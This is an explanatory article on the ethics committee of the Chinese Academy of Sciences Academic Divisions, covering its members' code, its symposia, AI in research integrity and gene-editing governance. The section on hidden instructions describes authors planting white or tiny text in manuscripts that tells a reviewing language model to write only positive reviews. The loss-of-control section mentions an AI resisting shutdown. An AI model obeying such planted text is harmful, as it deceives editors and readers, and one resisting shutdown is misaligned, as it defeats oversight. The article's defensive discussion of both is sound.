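# The Ethics Committee of the Chinese Academy of Sciences Academic Divisions

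## What is the committee, who runs it and how does it work?

The Scientific Ethical Construction Committee (科学道德建设委员会) is part of the Academic Divisions (学部) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), the country's leading scientific organisation. The Academic Divisions are the part of CAS that consists of elected scientists rather than laboratories. The committee covers the conduct of those scientists, the code that binds them, and research on science and technology ethics (科技伦理), the Chinese policy term for the values and rules of conduct that research and technology development should follow. The leadership of the Academic Divisions decided to create the committee in 1996. Hu Haiyan, a specialist in aerospace dynamics, was its director in July 2026.

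### The Academic Divisions

The Academic Divisions (CASAD) are the honorary society of scientists within CAS, which also runs research institutes and a system of higher education. According to CASAD's *History* (2024), they began on 1 June 1955 with 233 members, and they serve as the state's highest advisory body in science and technology. The six current divisions cover mathematics and physics, chemistry, life sciences and medicine, earth sciences, information technical sciences, and technological sciences. An election in November 2025 brought the membership to 908, plus 173 foreign members (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025). The title of CAS member (院士, often translated as "academician") is the highest academic honour in Chinese science, and the state confers it for life.

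The Academic Divisions once had far more power over research than they have now. According to the historian Wang Yangzong's *试谈中国科学院学部的初心使命及其历史贡献* (2025), before 1966 they guided the plans of the CAS institutes, assessed their work and decided on senior promotions. Their activity then stopped for more than a decade. After their revival in 1979, the members' assembly briefly became the highest decision-making body of CAS, until the central leadership turned it into an advisory body to the state in January 1984. Wang complains that by the end of the century the structure left the Academic Divisions with no direct connection to CAS headquarters or the institutes. Their ethics committee can therefore conduct studies, give advice and discipline the Divisions' members, but it cannot give orders to laboratories.

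The General Assembly of all members is the highest body. It meets every two years, elects the Presidium and amends the Statute, according to CASAD's *General Assembly* (2024). The Academic Divisions introduced the Statute on trial in 1992, and CASAD's *Members* describes it as the basis for all their other rules. The Presidium makes the decisions that matter most for the ethics committee. It created the committee, approves the members' code of conduct, and sets how many new members each election may add. Its Executive President, Hou Jianguo, is also president of CAS, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Leadership* page, so the society and the institutes have the same head despite their separate structures.

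Each division has its own standing committee. The ethics committee is one of the special committees (专门委员会), which handle business that crosses the divisions. Others deal with consultation, with academic work and publishing, and with science popularisation and education. The Bureau of Academic Divisions does the office work for all of them, and CASAD lists scientific ethics among the Bureau's duties, alongside elections, policy advice and publishing. Wang Dujin heads the Bureau, according to CASAD's *Bureau of Academic Divisions*. None of the Bureau's five departments has ethics in its title.

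### Origins, name and tasks

According to Wang, the Presidium decided in November 1996 to set up the committee. This was two years after the government established the present system of CAS membership. Members had already been pressing for attention to scientific morality since the 1980s, and in the 1990s the Academic Divisions put more weight on the example that members should set for society, according to Hu Minqi's front-page article in *China Science Daily*, *科学家精神领航，让科技向善而行* (2026).

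In Wang's account, state spending on science grew quickly around the turn of the century, and the organisers of funding decisions, prize juries and project appraisals kept inviting CAS members to take part because their presence made the outcome look legitimate. Members held little formal power but gained a good deal of informal power, which the public came to resent.

The committee's Chinese name fits these origins. 科学道德 means "scientific morality", roughly the personal conduct of scientists, and 建设 means "building" or "construction", which explains the awkward official English name. The name does not refer to technology ethics, such as what a society should do about gene editing or artificial intelligence, and the committee began its regular symposia on that subject only in 2011. CASAD, Wang and Hu Haiyan all credit the research on technology ethics to the 科学道德建设委员会. None of them uses the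 name 科技伦理研究委员会 ("Science and Technology Ethics Research Committee"), although it would describe this work fairly well.

Some similar names belong to other bodies. The Science and Technology Ethics Committee (院科技伦理委员会) coordinates ethics governance across all of CAS under a 2022 document of the CAS Party group (中国科学院党组, 2022). CAS also has an English page on a "Science and Ethics Committee", but the page does not connect that committee to the Academic Divisions.

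The remit has three parts, which CASAD's *Enforcement of Scientific Ethics* lists in a few lines:

- promoting scientific ethics, the scientific spirit and research integrity (honesty in doing and reporting research) among members, and producing publications on these subjects
- writing and revising codes of conduct for members, and investigating members whose actions violate scientific ethics or academic culture
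- organising and conducting research on science and technology ethics

The committee can investigate only CAS members, of whom there are about 900. If a doctoral student or staff researcher at a CAS institute fabricates data, someone else handles the case. The committee's research is not limited to members and covers technologies that most of them have never worked on.

### The members' code of conduct

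The written record of the committee's disciplinary side goes back to November 2001, when the Academic Divisions adopted guidelines on self-discipline for members (院士科学道德自律准则). Scott (2001) reported on the news site SciDev.Net that the code was nicknamed the "10 commandments" and required scientists to place the interests of the state, the people and all mankind above everything else. According to Scott, *People's Daily* linked the code to the arrival of a market economy, which the newspaper said had brought "neglect of morality and even moral degradation" to science and the rest of Chinese society. Lu Yongxiang, then president of CAS, told members to discipline themselves strictly, help young researchers and explain science to the public.

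At first, members were only urged to behave ethically. In October 2004, the Academic Divisions introduced a trial procedure for dealing with members who breach scientific morality (院士违背科学道德行为处理办法). In 2014, they issued a code of conduct for members (中国科学院院士行为规范).

The Statute sets the heaviest penalties. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Urges Academicians to Observe Laws, Ethics* (2016) reported that CAS had revised it that year so that members who seriously violate professional and social ethics are urged to give up the title. The revised Statute reserves revocation for members who both harm the national interest and break the law.

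CAS released the next version of the code in August 2023. Jiang (2023), in *Chinese Academy of Sciences amends regulations for academics*, reported in *China Daily* that the Presidium had approved it and that it contained 33 provisions in six chapters. By the count in Global Times that is one chapter and seven provisions more than in 2014, which puts the older code at 26 provisions in five chapters. The additional chapter is a list of prohibited behaviour. Members may no longer:

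- publicly express academic opinions that have nothing to do with their own professional field
- take part in activities under the title of "academician", unless CAS, the Chinese Academy of Engineering (its sister academy for engineers), an academic association or a journal organises the activity or has a connection with it
- help to set up non-academic venues that carry the title
- attend various kinds of business dinners and banquets
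- take on consultation, evaluation or assessment work outside their duties and field

Members who advise, teach or evaluate within their field must accept pay at national rates. They may not take personal favours in the election of new members, and their public statements must follow the general policy of the Communist Party's Central Committee, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Top Science Body to Experts*. The code therefore regulates political loyalty as well as scientific honesty.

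The ban on members commenting outside their fields drew the most attention. *Beijing Daily*, quoted by Sixth Tone, attributed it to some members' habit of commenting on subjects they did not study, which set off public quarrels and put the dignity of their title at risk. The newspaper also called the rule a protective shield, since it gives members a reason to decline requests for comment.

The limits on using the title exist because there is a market for it. Local governments set up "workstations" where members advise businesses, and a long list of names helps them show that they can attract talent. *Securities Times*, again as cited by Sixth Tone, reported that one specialist in digestive diseases joined more than 80 workstations within six months of election. That person belonged to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, so the case illustrates the general trade in titles, not a CAS member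 breaking a CAS rule.

The revision also came during a wider reform. In September 2022 a central Party commission under Xi Jinping adopted a document on the membership system of both academies, which aimed to make the title honorary and academic again. New CAS election rules followed in 2023. Wang supports the aim but doubts that rules for members can achieve it alone, because in Wang's analysis the members' informal privileges arise from the way China distributes research money and prizes. If this is right, a stricter code can make members more careful about which invitations they accept, but it won't stop people from inviting them.

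The ban also conflicts somewhat with the committee's own research, because questions in technology ethics usually involve more than one discipline. Hu Haiyan's field is the structural dynamics of flight vehicles, but as director he speaks in public about language models. A symposium of the Academic Divisions clearly falls within the exemption for appearing under the title of "academician", but Jiang mentions no similar exemption for opinions. Hu's preferred method of assembling research teams from many disciplines would at least reduce the problem.

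Who drafted each version is less certain. Wang credits the documents of 2001, 2004 and 2014 to the Academic Divisions as a whole, and Jiang mentions only the Presidium's approval of the 2023 text. CASAD lists writing and revising codes among the ethics tasks, so the committee probably drafted them, though neither Wang nor Jiang says so.

### The director

Hu Haiyan is a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, where he uses theory, computation and experiment to study how aircraft and other flight vehicles vibrate and how engineers can control them. He already held the post in March 2025, when the editorial board of the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* interviewed him for the seventieth anniversary of the Academic Divisions (*胡海岩：加强科技伦理治理 遴选培养优秀人才*, 2025). He was then also a member of the Presidium, which approves the members' code, so the committee had a seat on that body.

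Hu Minqi still called him director on 8 July 2026. Two days later, more than 500 CAS members met in Beijing for a plenary session during their 22nd General Assembly. Bao Xinhe presided as director of the committee for academic work and publication, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *CAS Members Convene in Beijing for Plenary Session* (2026). General assemblies elect the Presidium and can lead to changes in leadership, so the title Hu used on 8 July does not show who has directed the ethics committee since then.

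Scientists who speak at the committee's meetings are not necessarily members of it. Mei Hong of Peking University and Tan Tieniu of Nanjing University spoke at the 2025 symposium, and CASAD's *Symposium on Science and Technology Ethics* (2025) identifies both as CAS members but mentions no committee post for either.

### Studies, symposia and books

Hu told the *Bulletin* that in an ordinary year the committee commissions several studies and holds one symposium. Hu Minqi lists some of the study topics. Two concern the conduct of scientists: the state of scientific morality in China and abroad, and the causes of research-integrity problems in fields such as medicine and information technology. The others cover the ethics and oversight of infectious-disease emergencies, the regulation of research on human embryos and on chimeras (organisms that combine cells from different species), and the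 ethics of digital technology. The results should be attributed primarily to the researchers who carry out the studies, and the views expressed at the symposia to the individual speakers. The code of conduct is the only part of the committee's work that is binding, once the Presidium has approved it.

The annual symposium began in 2011 and seems to have skipped a year, since CASAD counted 14 rather than 15 by September 2025. The subjects have followed public controversy fairly closely: genetically modified organisms, stem cells, environmental ethics, research evaluation, ethics education, the design of China's governance system, open science, bioethics and artificial intelligence. The gatherings are fairly small, with a little over 70 people attending in 2025.

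In 2024 the committee tried a different format by inviting more than ten well-known foreign scholars to Shanghai. Hu judged it a success, and the international version now takes place every two years. His reasons for it are that scientists in other countries face similar problems, and that China should speak for developing countries as well as for itself because rules on technology have to suit a country's stage of development. CASAD's *2026 International Symposium on Ethics in Science and Technology* (2026), published in September, announced a second international meeting for that November in Haikou, the capital of Hainan province. The joint organisers were Hainan Medical University and the CAS Research Center of Scientific Norms and Ethics, which supports the committee's work.

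The rest of the programme is publishing, much of which celebrates scientists. The Academic Divisions have published nearly 40 biographies of CAS members since 2010, and the committee has held yearly events since 2017 for members born a hundred years earlier. Hu Haiyan argues that the biographies are urgent because the oldest members are dying and their papers and memories may be lost. He also wants the members' lives to serve as a moral example, so the books fall under the committee's task of promoting good conduct.

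The newest project is a book series on technology ethics (科技伦理丛书), with CAS members leading or joining the research and writing. Hu told Hu Minqi that the series differs from similar works because its authors know research first-hand, so they understand how a field has developed and notice early where a technology might go wrong. He expects this to keep the books free of empty talk and preaching. The editors aim to start from real disputes, including sensitive ones, to get the science right before judging it, and to draw on foreign scholarship while looking for an approach that suits Chinese conditions. Hu is describing his own committee's product. His argument is sound on technical accuracy, but scientists often have a stake in their field's freedom to continue, and the series will need its ethicists to challenge them on that point.

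## What has it said about artificial intelligence?

Most of what the committee has said publicly about artificial intelligence (AI) concerns how scientists use it in their own work, for example to write papers, analyse data or review manuscripts. The fullest discussion took place at the annual symposium in September 2025. Hu Haiyan had raised some of the same worries in an interview six months earlier. A different body, the CAS Research Integrity Committee, issued the detailed rules on AI for CAS researchers in September 2024.

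### The 2025 symposium

The committee held a symposium in Beijing on 26 September 2025, on the theme "Research Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence". According to CASAD, the aim was to produce suggestions for improving China's research-integrity system. CASAD's report of the meeting begins with three abuses: using AI to reword existing content, to embellish data, and to ghostwrite. It also lists problems that arise without bad intent. When an algorithm does part of the research, it becomes harder to tell who contributed what, to follow the process, and to interpret the results.

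Hu told the meeting that the technology for detecting AI output lags behind the technology for generating it. In his view, traditional plagiarism checks are becoming less effective and misconduct is becoming harder to spot. He also mentioned the many retractions over randomly generated content and false citations, which have worried researchers internationally.

Plagiarism software compares a manuscript with a store of existing documents and marks the passages that match. A language model writes new sentences, so the software may find no matches. Su Qi's *AI时代的学术诚信* (2026), a set of teaching slides from Xiamen University, gives the same explanation but also includes a case in which an ordinary check did find matches. In early 2025 a graduate student lost a degree for buying an AI-generated thesis, and the university's plagiarism check had found an 83% overlap with other documents. The thesis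 also cited works that do not exist and contained contradictory data. This one case can't show how often the old checks succeed, because theses that pass them never become cases.

Dedicated AI detectors instead use statistical features of the wording to estimate the likelihood that a model wrote the text. They can't supply a matching original as proof, and a writer can make detection harder by reworking the output. A detector strict enough to catch most machine-written text will also flag some honest authors. Hu's claim is plausible, but CASAD reports no error rates for any detector, so readers can tell little about how large the lag is.

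Hu's claim applies best to fluent prose, and it is also weaker for kinds of fraud that leave traces an editor can check. An editor who doubts a reference, for example, can look it up. The Falling Walls Foundation (2025), which runs a science summit in Berlin, recommended that journals use AI tools in their first screening, with people overseeing the process, to find invented references, manipulated images and traces of paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers). This is a proposal rather than a test result, and the publisher Springer Nature supported the event behind it.

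Sometimes detection technology is irrelevant. In February 2024, the journal *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review article with an AI-generated picture of a rat with enormous and anatomically impossible genitals, along with diagrams full of meaningless labels. The authors had disclosed that they used the image generator Midjourney, which the publisher's policy allowed. Readers noticed the pictures immediately, and the journal retracted the article within days. One reviewer later said that he had assessed only the science and that the publisher was responsible for deciding whether to use the images.

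### Errors, authorship and hidden instructions

Mei Hong, who Xinhua reports became the first president of a new national society for technology ethics in November 2026, gave the 2025 symposium two reasons why AI makes familiar kinds of misconduct worse. Generative AI is fast, which greatly reduces the effort fraud takes. Its output is also well structured, properly formatted and grammatical, so reviewers find it harder to judge. The second reason matters because reviewers have limited time, and many probably treat careless presentation as a warning sign.

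Mei then asked who is responsible when a model "hallucinates", or presents false statements as fact. Rules on research integrity generally punish deliberate or reckless falsehood and excuse honest mistakes. If hallucinations count as honest mistakes, a researcher can blame the software for every invented reference. If users always carry the full blame, a careful researcher who checked a hundred references and missed one is treated the same as someone who checked none. It seems more sensible to ask whether the researcher made a reasonable effort to check. The CAS Research Integrity Committee had taken roughly this position a year before, when it objected to the use of unverified AI text.

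Mei also asked whether a large model can be an author or co-author. CASAD does not report an answer. The usual argument against model authorship is that authors have to answer for their work, and a model cannot appear before a misconduct inquiry or accept a penalty. A supporter could object that leaving the model out hides a real contribution, but a paper can address most of that objection by explaining in detail what the model did.

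The newest trick Mei described targets peer review, in which other scientists assess a manuscript before publication. Some authors add an instruction to write only a positive review, which they can hide from human readers by using white or very small type. If a reviewer gives the file to a language model, the software extracts all of the text, and the model may follow the hidden instruction as if it came from the reviewer. Whether this works depends on the model and on how the reviewing tool prepares the text. CASAD's report shows that the tactic exists, but it contains no trials or count of affected papers, so it doesn't show how effective or common the tactic is.

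The trick works only if two people misbehave, or are at least careless. The author has to hide the instruction, and the reviewer has to let a model judge the paper. Journals can search manuscripts for invisible text, which is probably easier than detecting whether a model wrote a paragraph. They can also forbid reviewers to use AI, but they would then need a way to detect its use.

### False content and the proposed remedies

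Tan Tieniu, Party secretary of Nanjing University, argued that false AI-generated material could have serious long-term consequences if it enters academic communication undetected. Scientists build on earlier papers without repeating every experiment, so a false result can spread through citations. Language models can also absorb it from the literature and reproduce it for new readers.

CASAD illustrates the danger with independent online media accounts that published invented science news and attributed made-up results to top universities. These cases show that fabricated science can reach a wide public, but they are weaker evidence for Tan's point because fake news items do not go through peer review and researchers are less likely to cite them.

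Mei proposed more theoretical work and case studies on how AI affects research integrity, ethics education alongside training in AI skills, and an international consensus on governance. Tan wanted to combine technical tools with better management, formal rules with education, and domestic measures with international cooperation. These proposals are vague enough that it is hard to disagree with them. In CASAD's report, neither speaker says which institution should act first, who would pay for the training, or what should happen to a researcher who breaks the rules.

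According to CASAD's *Academics Address Risks of AI Misuse* (2025), more than 100 researchers met in Beijing that December for the second Yuyuantan Conference on Research Integrity, which released version 3.0 of a guideline on AI-generated content in academic publishing. The guideline allows researchers to use AI to collect and sort references and summarise their conclusions, but requires them to verify every citation by hand. CASAD presents the meeting as an activity of members, so the guideline should not count as a position of the ethics committee.

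### The 2024 reminder on AI use

Researchers at the CAS institutes already had written guidance by then. On 10 September 2024 the CAS Research Integrity Committee (中国科学院科研道德委员会) published *关于在科研活动中规范使用人工智能技术的诚信提醒* (2024), an "integrity reminder" in eight points for staff and students. The points cover research from the choice of topic to peer review.

| Activity | What researchers may or should do | What the committee opposes |
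|---|---|---|
| Choosing a topic and searching the literature | Use AI to follow new research and collect references, and check that its information is true | Direct use of unverified AI-generated surveys, topic proposals or literature reviews |
| Writing applications | Take responsibility for any AI-generated content and disclose it in full | Direct use of unverified AI-generated applications |
| Collecting and using data | Disclose AI-generated simulation or test data, and any AI statistical analysis of raw data | Passing off AI-generated data as experimental data |
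| Making figures, audio and video | Use AI as an aid, label the output and disclose the use | Letting AI generate them directly |
| Writing up results | Use AI to organise existing theory, materials and methods, polish language, translate and check format | AI-generated content as the core innovation, and entirely AI-generated papers or reference lists |
| Peer review | Keep review information off platforms that the organisers have not approved | Writing review comments with AI |
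| Disclosure | State the tool's name, version, date and manner of use | Any undeclared use |
| Choosing a tool | Use services registered with the state | Uses that endanger data security, infringe intellectual property or leak private information |

The wording is mostly mild. The committee "opposes" (反对) certain practices, and its only unqualified "must not" (不得) bans uploading review information to unapproved platforms. It names no penalties and leaves each institute to arrange training suited to its disciplines.

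Even so, the reminder settles more questions than the symposium did a year later. Applicants are responsible for AI-generated content in their applications, so they can't easily blame the software for a hallucination. The reminder has no explicit rule on listing models as authors, but researchers are to declare AI tools in the notes, acknowledgements, references or appendix, which suggests that the tools don't belong in the author list. If reviewers write their own comments, as the committee wants, a hidden instruction to a model is much less likely to influence the review.

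However, the scheme relies heavily on disclosure, where Hu's point about detection matters most. Reporting the use of AI invites questions that researchers can often avoid by keeping quiet. The duty to disclose is also so broad that, read literally, it applies to someone who has used a translation tool on a single paragraph. If many people ignore it in trivial cases, they may stop taking it seriously in important ones. The objection to AI-generated content as the core innovation is also dated, because it rests on the assumption that AI assists with research while people supply the new ideas.

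### Hu Haiyan's three tasks

In his 24 March 2025 interview with the *Bulletin*, Hu's main example was DeepSeek, the Chinese language model that had become widely popular in the previous months. He said that it brought a lot of convenience but also a lot to worry about, and that technology ethics must constrain its use in scientific writing. He said that graduate students see it as a convenient writing tool and that, as a university teacher, he was very worried they would use it to complete their theses.

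Hu used this disagreement to explain why governance is difficult. A product's developer has its own goals and values, which may not match what users experience, and users disagree among themselves. He therefore described governance as a process in which different parties negotiate and cooperate. He based his proposals on the 2022 Opinions, a document from the Communist Party and the State Council (China's cabinet) on strengthening the governance of technology ethics. He called it a milestone and thought three tasks should come next.

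The first is to improve the capacity for governance. Hu wants universities and research institutes to have a strict system of ethics review (科技伦理审查), in which a committee examines research projects for ethical risk, and to make it part of staff assessment and promotion. Linking review to promotion could work, since academics pay attention to what advances their careers. But ethics review is a poor answer to Hu's own example, because a committee normally examines a project's plan and can't tell from a harmless plan whether the student will later write the thesis with DeepSeek. Supervisors and examiners are better placed to find out, perhaps by questioning the student about the work in person.

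The second task is education. According to Hu, ethics teaching covers all of medical education in China, but coverage in the sciences, engineering and agriculture is less certain. Research universities may do fairly well, but teaching-focused universities may offer hardly any, even though their students now use AI too. He said there are too few teachers who can give a full course on technology ethics, and too few who can build the subject into specialist courses. The second kind may be harder to find, because an engineering lecturer would need to know enough ethics to raise the right problem at the right point in the course.

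The third task is research on governance. Hu looked beyond academic writing to driverless vehicles, machine translation and brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine. He wanted universities, institutes and companies to jointly study how to regulate the development of these technologies, the products and their markets. Including companies makes sense because they know their products best, but they also have a financial interest in the result. In the interview, Hu did not discuss how to handle that conflict.

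### The Shanghai symposium

The committee's first international symposium took place in Shanghai on 14 October 2024. CASAD's *2024 Science and Technology International Ethics Symposium Held in Shanghai* (2024) names CAS's Institutes of Science and Development and the CAS Shanghai Branch as the organisers. Hu told the *Bulletin* that the Chinese and foreign scholars who took part had reached consensus on several points about AI and about the life sciences and medicine. He did not say what the points were or mention a joint statement.

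There is a good case for Hu's view that rules should suit a country's stage of development. A country with few trained reviewers can't run the same approval system as a rich one, and strict rules may do more harm where people still lack basic services that a new technology could provide. If a few wealthy countries write the rules for everyone, they may also overlook other countries' interests.

The argument is less convincing for AI in research. Scientists everywhere read and cite the same journals, so an invented result does the same damage whether it comes from a rich country or a poor one. Hu also said that China's science now develops in step with the rest of the world. If so, China's stage of development gives it little reason to adopt looser rules than other leading scientific countries. He gave no example of a rule that should differ between countries, so it is hard to know how far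 he would take the principle. Mei's call for a global consensus is compatible with the principle only if countries can agree on a set of minimum rules and decide the rest for themselves.

### The digital technology study and advice to the government

Hu Minqi's article gives no authors, dates or findings for the committee's study of the ethics of digital technology (数字技术的伦理研究), so the title shows little except that the committee thought the subject worth funding. The article also lists a past symposium on AI ethics, which may be the Shanghai meeting. Hu Minqi's own examples of ethical problems caused by AI are data ownership, privacy and algorithmic bias.

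CAS members can also advise the government through consultation reports (咨询报告). These policy studies often remain unpublished, so members may have given more advice on AI than is publicly known. The consultation project that Hu Haiyan described to the *Bulletin* was about how to educate and train leading specialists for China's defence industry, not about AI.

### Loss of control

Some researchers and officials worry that people could lose control of advanced AI, so that a system acts against its operators' wishes and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Hu's interview does not mention this danger, and neither do CASAD's report of the 2025 symposium, Hu Minqi's article or the CAS reminder on AI use. The symposium and the reminder were about research integrity, so their omission is unsurprising. The interview was broader, but Hu chose examples of problems with how people use or sell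 a technology. Hu mentions a consensus on AI without describing it, so the Shanghai participants may have discussed the safety of advanced models.

The subject came up elsewhere in Chinese technology ethics at about the same time. The Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2024) reported a speech at the Pujiang Innovation Forum in September 2024 by Gao Wen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who led the AI subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. Gao said that some scientists want full vigilance now, while others think the technology does not need braking yet. Whichever side is right, he considered it practical to design a switch into AI systems, just as a manufacturer installs the brakes while building a car. The comparison is a good argument for preparing early, but it leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike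 a car, might try to stop people from braking it.

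## What has it done on gene editing and the life sciences?

On 26 November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos his team had edited. The team used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to disable CCR5, a gene that allows HIV to infect cells. According to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, the fathers in the experiment had HIV and the mothers did not. The team wanted to make the children resistant to the virus.

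The girls had little to gain from this. CiRA, Kyoto University's *Comments on claims that a Chinese scientist created twin girls* (2018) pointed out that parents can already avoid passing on HIV through methods including in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and Caesarean section. The editing exposed the girls to risks that nobody could measure. CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place, and descendants can inherit any mistake made in an embryo. More than 100 Chinese scientists called such editing risky and unjustified in an open letter, according to Shepherd and Ruwitch's Reuters report *Scientists, officials in China abhor gene editing that geneticist claims* (2018).

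The experiment also broke Chinese rules. Ethical guidelines from 2003 limit research on human embryos to the first 14 days and forbid implanting a research embryo in a person or an animal. However, a breach of the guidelines carried no specific charge or sentence, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025). On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen instead convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court found that all three had knowingly violated Chinese regulations, according to *Human genome editing*.

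CAS had already co-hosted an international summit in Washington in December 2015, whose organising committee called clinical use of heritable editing irresponsible, according to the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018). Wang, Zhai and colleagues responded to He Jiankui's announcement in *Gene-edited babies* (2018) on behalf of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, a different organisation from CAS.

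### Lin Qishui's bioethics study

The Academic Divisions commissioned a study of bioethics before the scandal. A task force under the CAS member Lin Qishui used the results to write *Recommendation for Establishing a National Bioethics Commission* (2017), which describes many of the weaknesses in ethics review that people complained about a year later. The recommendation credits the Academic Divisions as a whole, so the ethics committee's part in the study is uncertain.

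Lin's team found that ethics review was often a formality. When an international drug trial failed review at one Chinese institution, the overseas researchers could try again with another partner. Some Chinese researchers asked for a review only after finishing the experiment, when they were about to publish. A hospital's ethics committee might report to several government departments, but no organisation supervised its work or settled disagreements between committees. The team gave no figures for how often any of this happened.

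Its main proposal was a permanent National Bioethics Commission under the State Council, with sub-commissions on subjects such as stem cells, laboratory animals and food safety. Lawyers, psychologists and representatives of social organisations would sit on it alongside scientists. The commission would promote legislation and write common principles for the ethics committees below it.

It is uncertain whether such a commission would have stopped He Jiankui. A hospital linked to the experiment suggested that someone had forged its ethical approval, according to Shepherd and Ruwitch. A national body that only writes principles would not notice a forged form, but it might if it also kept a register of approved projects and checked it with the hospitals. Lin's team made a related complaint, that institutions seldom filed their reviews with the authorities.

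### The 2019 symposium

The committee's 2019 symposium discussed the ethical problems of Chinese science in an international setting. Fang Quyun reported on the meeting in *Guangming Daily* on 1 August (*科学研究怎样守好伦理之门*, 2019). Pei Gang, a CAS member, told the meeting that scientific morality and technology ethics had become important parts of scientific development. Ouyang Zhongcan, another member, argued that ethical regulation had become more necessary because gene editing and AI were changing human life and even overturning the rules of natural evolution.

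Xu Zhihong, a plant biologist and former president of Peking University, said that edits to a genome are hard to reverse and can pass to the next generation, so experiments on people make the safety and ethical problems more acute. He traced the controversy to April 2015, when a team at Sun Yat-sen University became the first to use CRISPR on human embryos. The team hoped to find a treatment for β-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease common among children in southern China.

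The embryos in that experiment, which hospitals had discarded, had three sets of chromosomes instead of two and could not have developed into babies. The work still divided scientists. According to Zou and colleagues, the Chinese bioethicist Qiu Renzong defended it as basic research but opposed any attempt to start a pregnancy. Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR, thought researchers still had much to learn from mice and nonhuman primates first.

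Chang Zengyi, a life scientist at Peking University, told the symposium that research and its applications need separate standards. He said the search for natural laws should have no limit, while ethics and law should constrain how people use the results. This principle would sensibly allow the 2015 experiment and forbid the 2018 one. But it is too permissive about research, which can do harm even if nobody applies the results. For example, another speaker, Li Dongfeng of South China Normal University, described seeing many students, over more than 30 years of teaching, show so little respect for life in animal experiments that the laboratory became a "slaughterhouse".

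Chang also warned against confusing technology ethics with research integrity. Technology ethics depends on a consensus that can shift as people learn more about a technology, while research integrity is a matter of professional conduct and needs clear rules. The committee is responsible for both, and He Jiankui's case involved both if the forgery allegation is correct.

Zhai Xiaomei, a bioethicist at Peking Union Medical College who had co-signed the medical academy's response, distinguished safety concerns from basic moral disagreement. She thought time usually settles safety concerns, and gave IVF as an example. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, but Robert Edwards, who helped develop the technique, received the Nobel Prize only in 2010. The comparison works less well for embryo editing, because doctors could judge IVF largely by the health of the children it produced, whereas some effects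 of a heritable edit might appear only in later generations.

The speakers asked for several reforms:

- Xu wanted the state to set clear penalties, create a national authority with legal powers, and organise an ethics committee that spans government departments. He also asked for better training for scientists and more dialogue with the public.
- Li wanted ethics committees to settle in advance who supervises research, how they do it, and what happens when something goes wrong.
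- Lei Ruipeng, a philosopher at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, wanted experts from several disciplines to consider ethics from the start of a project.
- Liu Zhao, a legal scholar at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, wanted law and ethics to work together, because punishing people afterwards no longer suits new technologies.

Liu added that ethical rules exist to protect scientists, not to restrict them. This argument may help win scientists over, but the gene-edited children were the people who most needed protection in 2018.

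### Xu Zhihong's gene-editing study

Xu was also the corresponding author of a study that the Academic Divisions funded through their programme on technology ethics. Wang Huiyuan and colleagues published the results in *基因编辑技术伦理治理探讨* in November 2021. The grant number contains the year 2017, so the project probably began before He Jiankui's announcement. Two of the eight authors worked at the Academic Divisions, but the paper does not present its conclusions as the committee's position.

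The review sorts the ethical problems into technical, social and ecological ones. On the technical side, it cites one experiment in which 22% of the cells had extensive mutations around the edited gene, and another in which about half of the embryos lost a whole chromosome or large pieces of one. Researchers therefore cannot yet compare the risks and benefits confidently. The social problems include parents selecting their children's traits, the possibility that children might later disagree with a choice made for them, and unequal access to treatment. The ecological problems concern the human gene pool and effects over several generations.

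The team also searched an international database and found only 587 papers on the ethics of gene editing as of October 2021, less than 2% of all papers on the technology. More than 60% of the ethics papers had appeared since the He Jiankui case. China ranked second for papers on the technology and fourth for papers on its ethics. The team concluded that ethical research was lagging. The ethics papers' publication dates support this better than their small share does, since one ethics paper can cover hundreds of experiments.

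Under the recommendations, the government should assess a project's social and safety risks before funding it and write guiding principles for medical research with gene editing. Research institutions should carry the main responsibility for supervision and keep their ethics committees independent. Oversight should fit each technology, and scientists should learn to recognise how others might misuse their work. Funders, journals and the media should take part in the ethical discussion. The most concrete proposal is the one for guiding principles, which should include specific methods and standards for testing safety before clinical use.

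### Genetically modified organisms and stem cells

Hu Minqi's list of the committee's symposium themes begins with genetically modified organisms and stem cells, so those symposia were probably among the earliest. Hu does not report who spoke or what they concluded.

In one of the two commissioned studies, Lin's team saw the dispute over transgenic organisms as a conflict of values and interests that scientific evidence alone could not settle, and hoped that a national commission could help the two sides reach agreement. The team's main example of divided supervision was stem cell work, which moves from basic research to clinics through institutions controlled by different departments. In the other study, Wang Huiyuan and colleagues noted that many European countries regulate gene-edited crops like other genetically modified crops, while Japan and Brazil do not.

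### Chimeras and infectious disease

The national guidelines *人—非人动物嵌合体研究伦理指引* (2024) cover chimeras that researchers make by putting human cells into an animal or its embryo. Scientists use them to study human development, model diseases and test drugs, and hope eventually to grow human organs for transplant.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Human-Nonhuman Chimeras* says the most common objection is that creating creatures that are half human and half animal interferes with nature. Others think the work violates the dignity of the embryo, an argument that depends on the embryo's moral status. A more practical worry is that human cells might spread to an animal's brain. If they changed what the animal could think or feel, researchers would no longer know how they should treat it.

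Hu Minqi gives only the title of the committee's study on embryos and chimeras, so the study's recommendations cannot be compared with the 2024 guidelines. Those guidelines allow chimera experiments only when no feasible alternative exists. They also let donors decide which studies may use their cells. This matters because someone who donates cells for ordinary medical research may not want them in a pig embryo.

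Hu also gives no authors, findings or date for the study of infectious-disease emergencies, so it is unclear whether the committee ordered it before or after the Covid-19 pandemic began.

### Later rules on embryo editing

Chinese law became much stricter after 2018. The Civil Code of May 2020 requires medical and research work on human genes and embryos to respect the law, human health, ethics and the public interest. In December 2020, an amendment to the Criminal Law created a specific crime of illegal genome editing and embryo cloning. New rules on ethics review came in 2023, and guidelines on human genome editing followed in July 2024.

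| Request | Later development |
|---|---|
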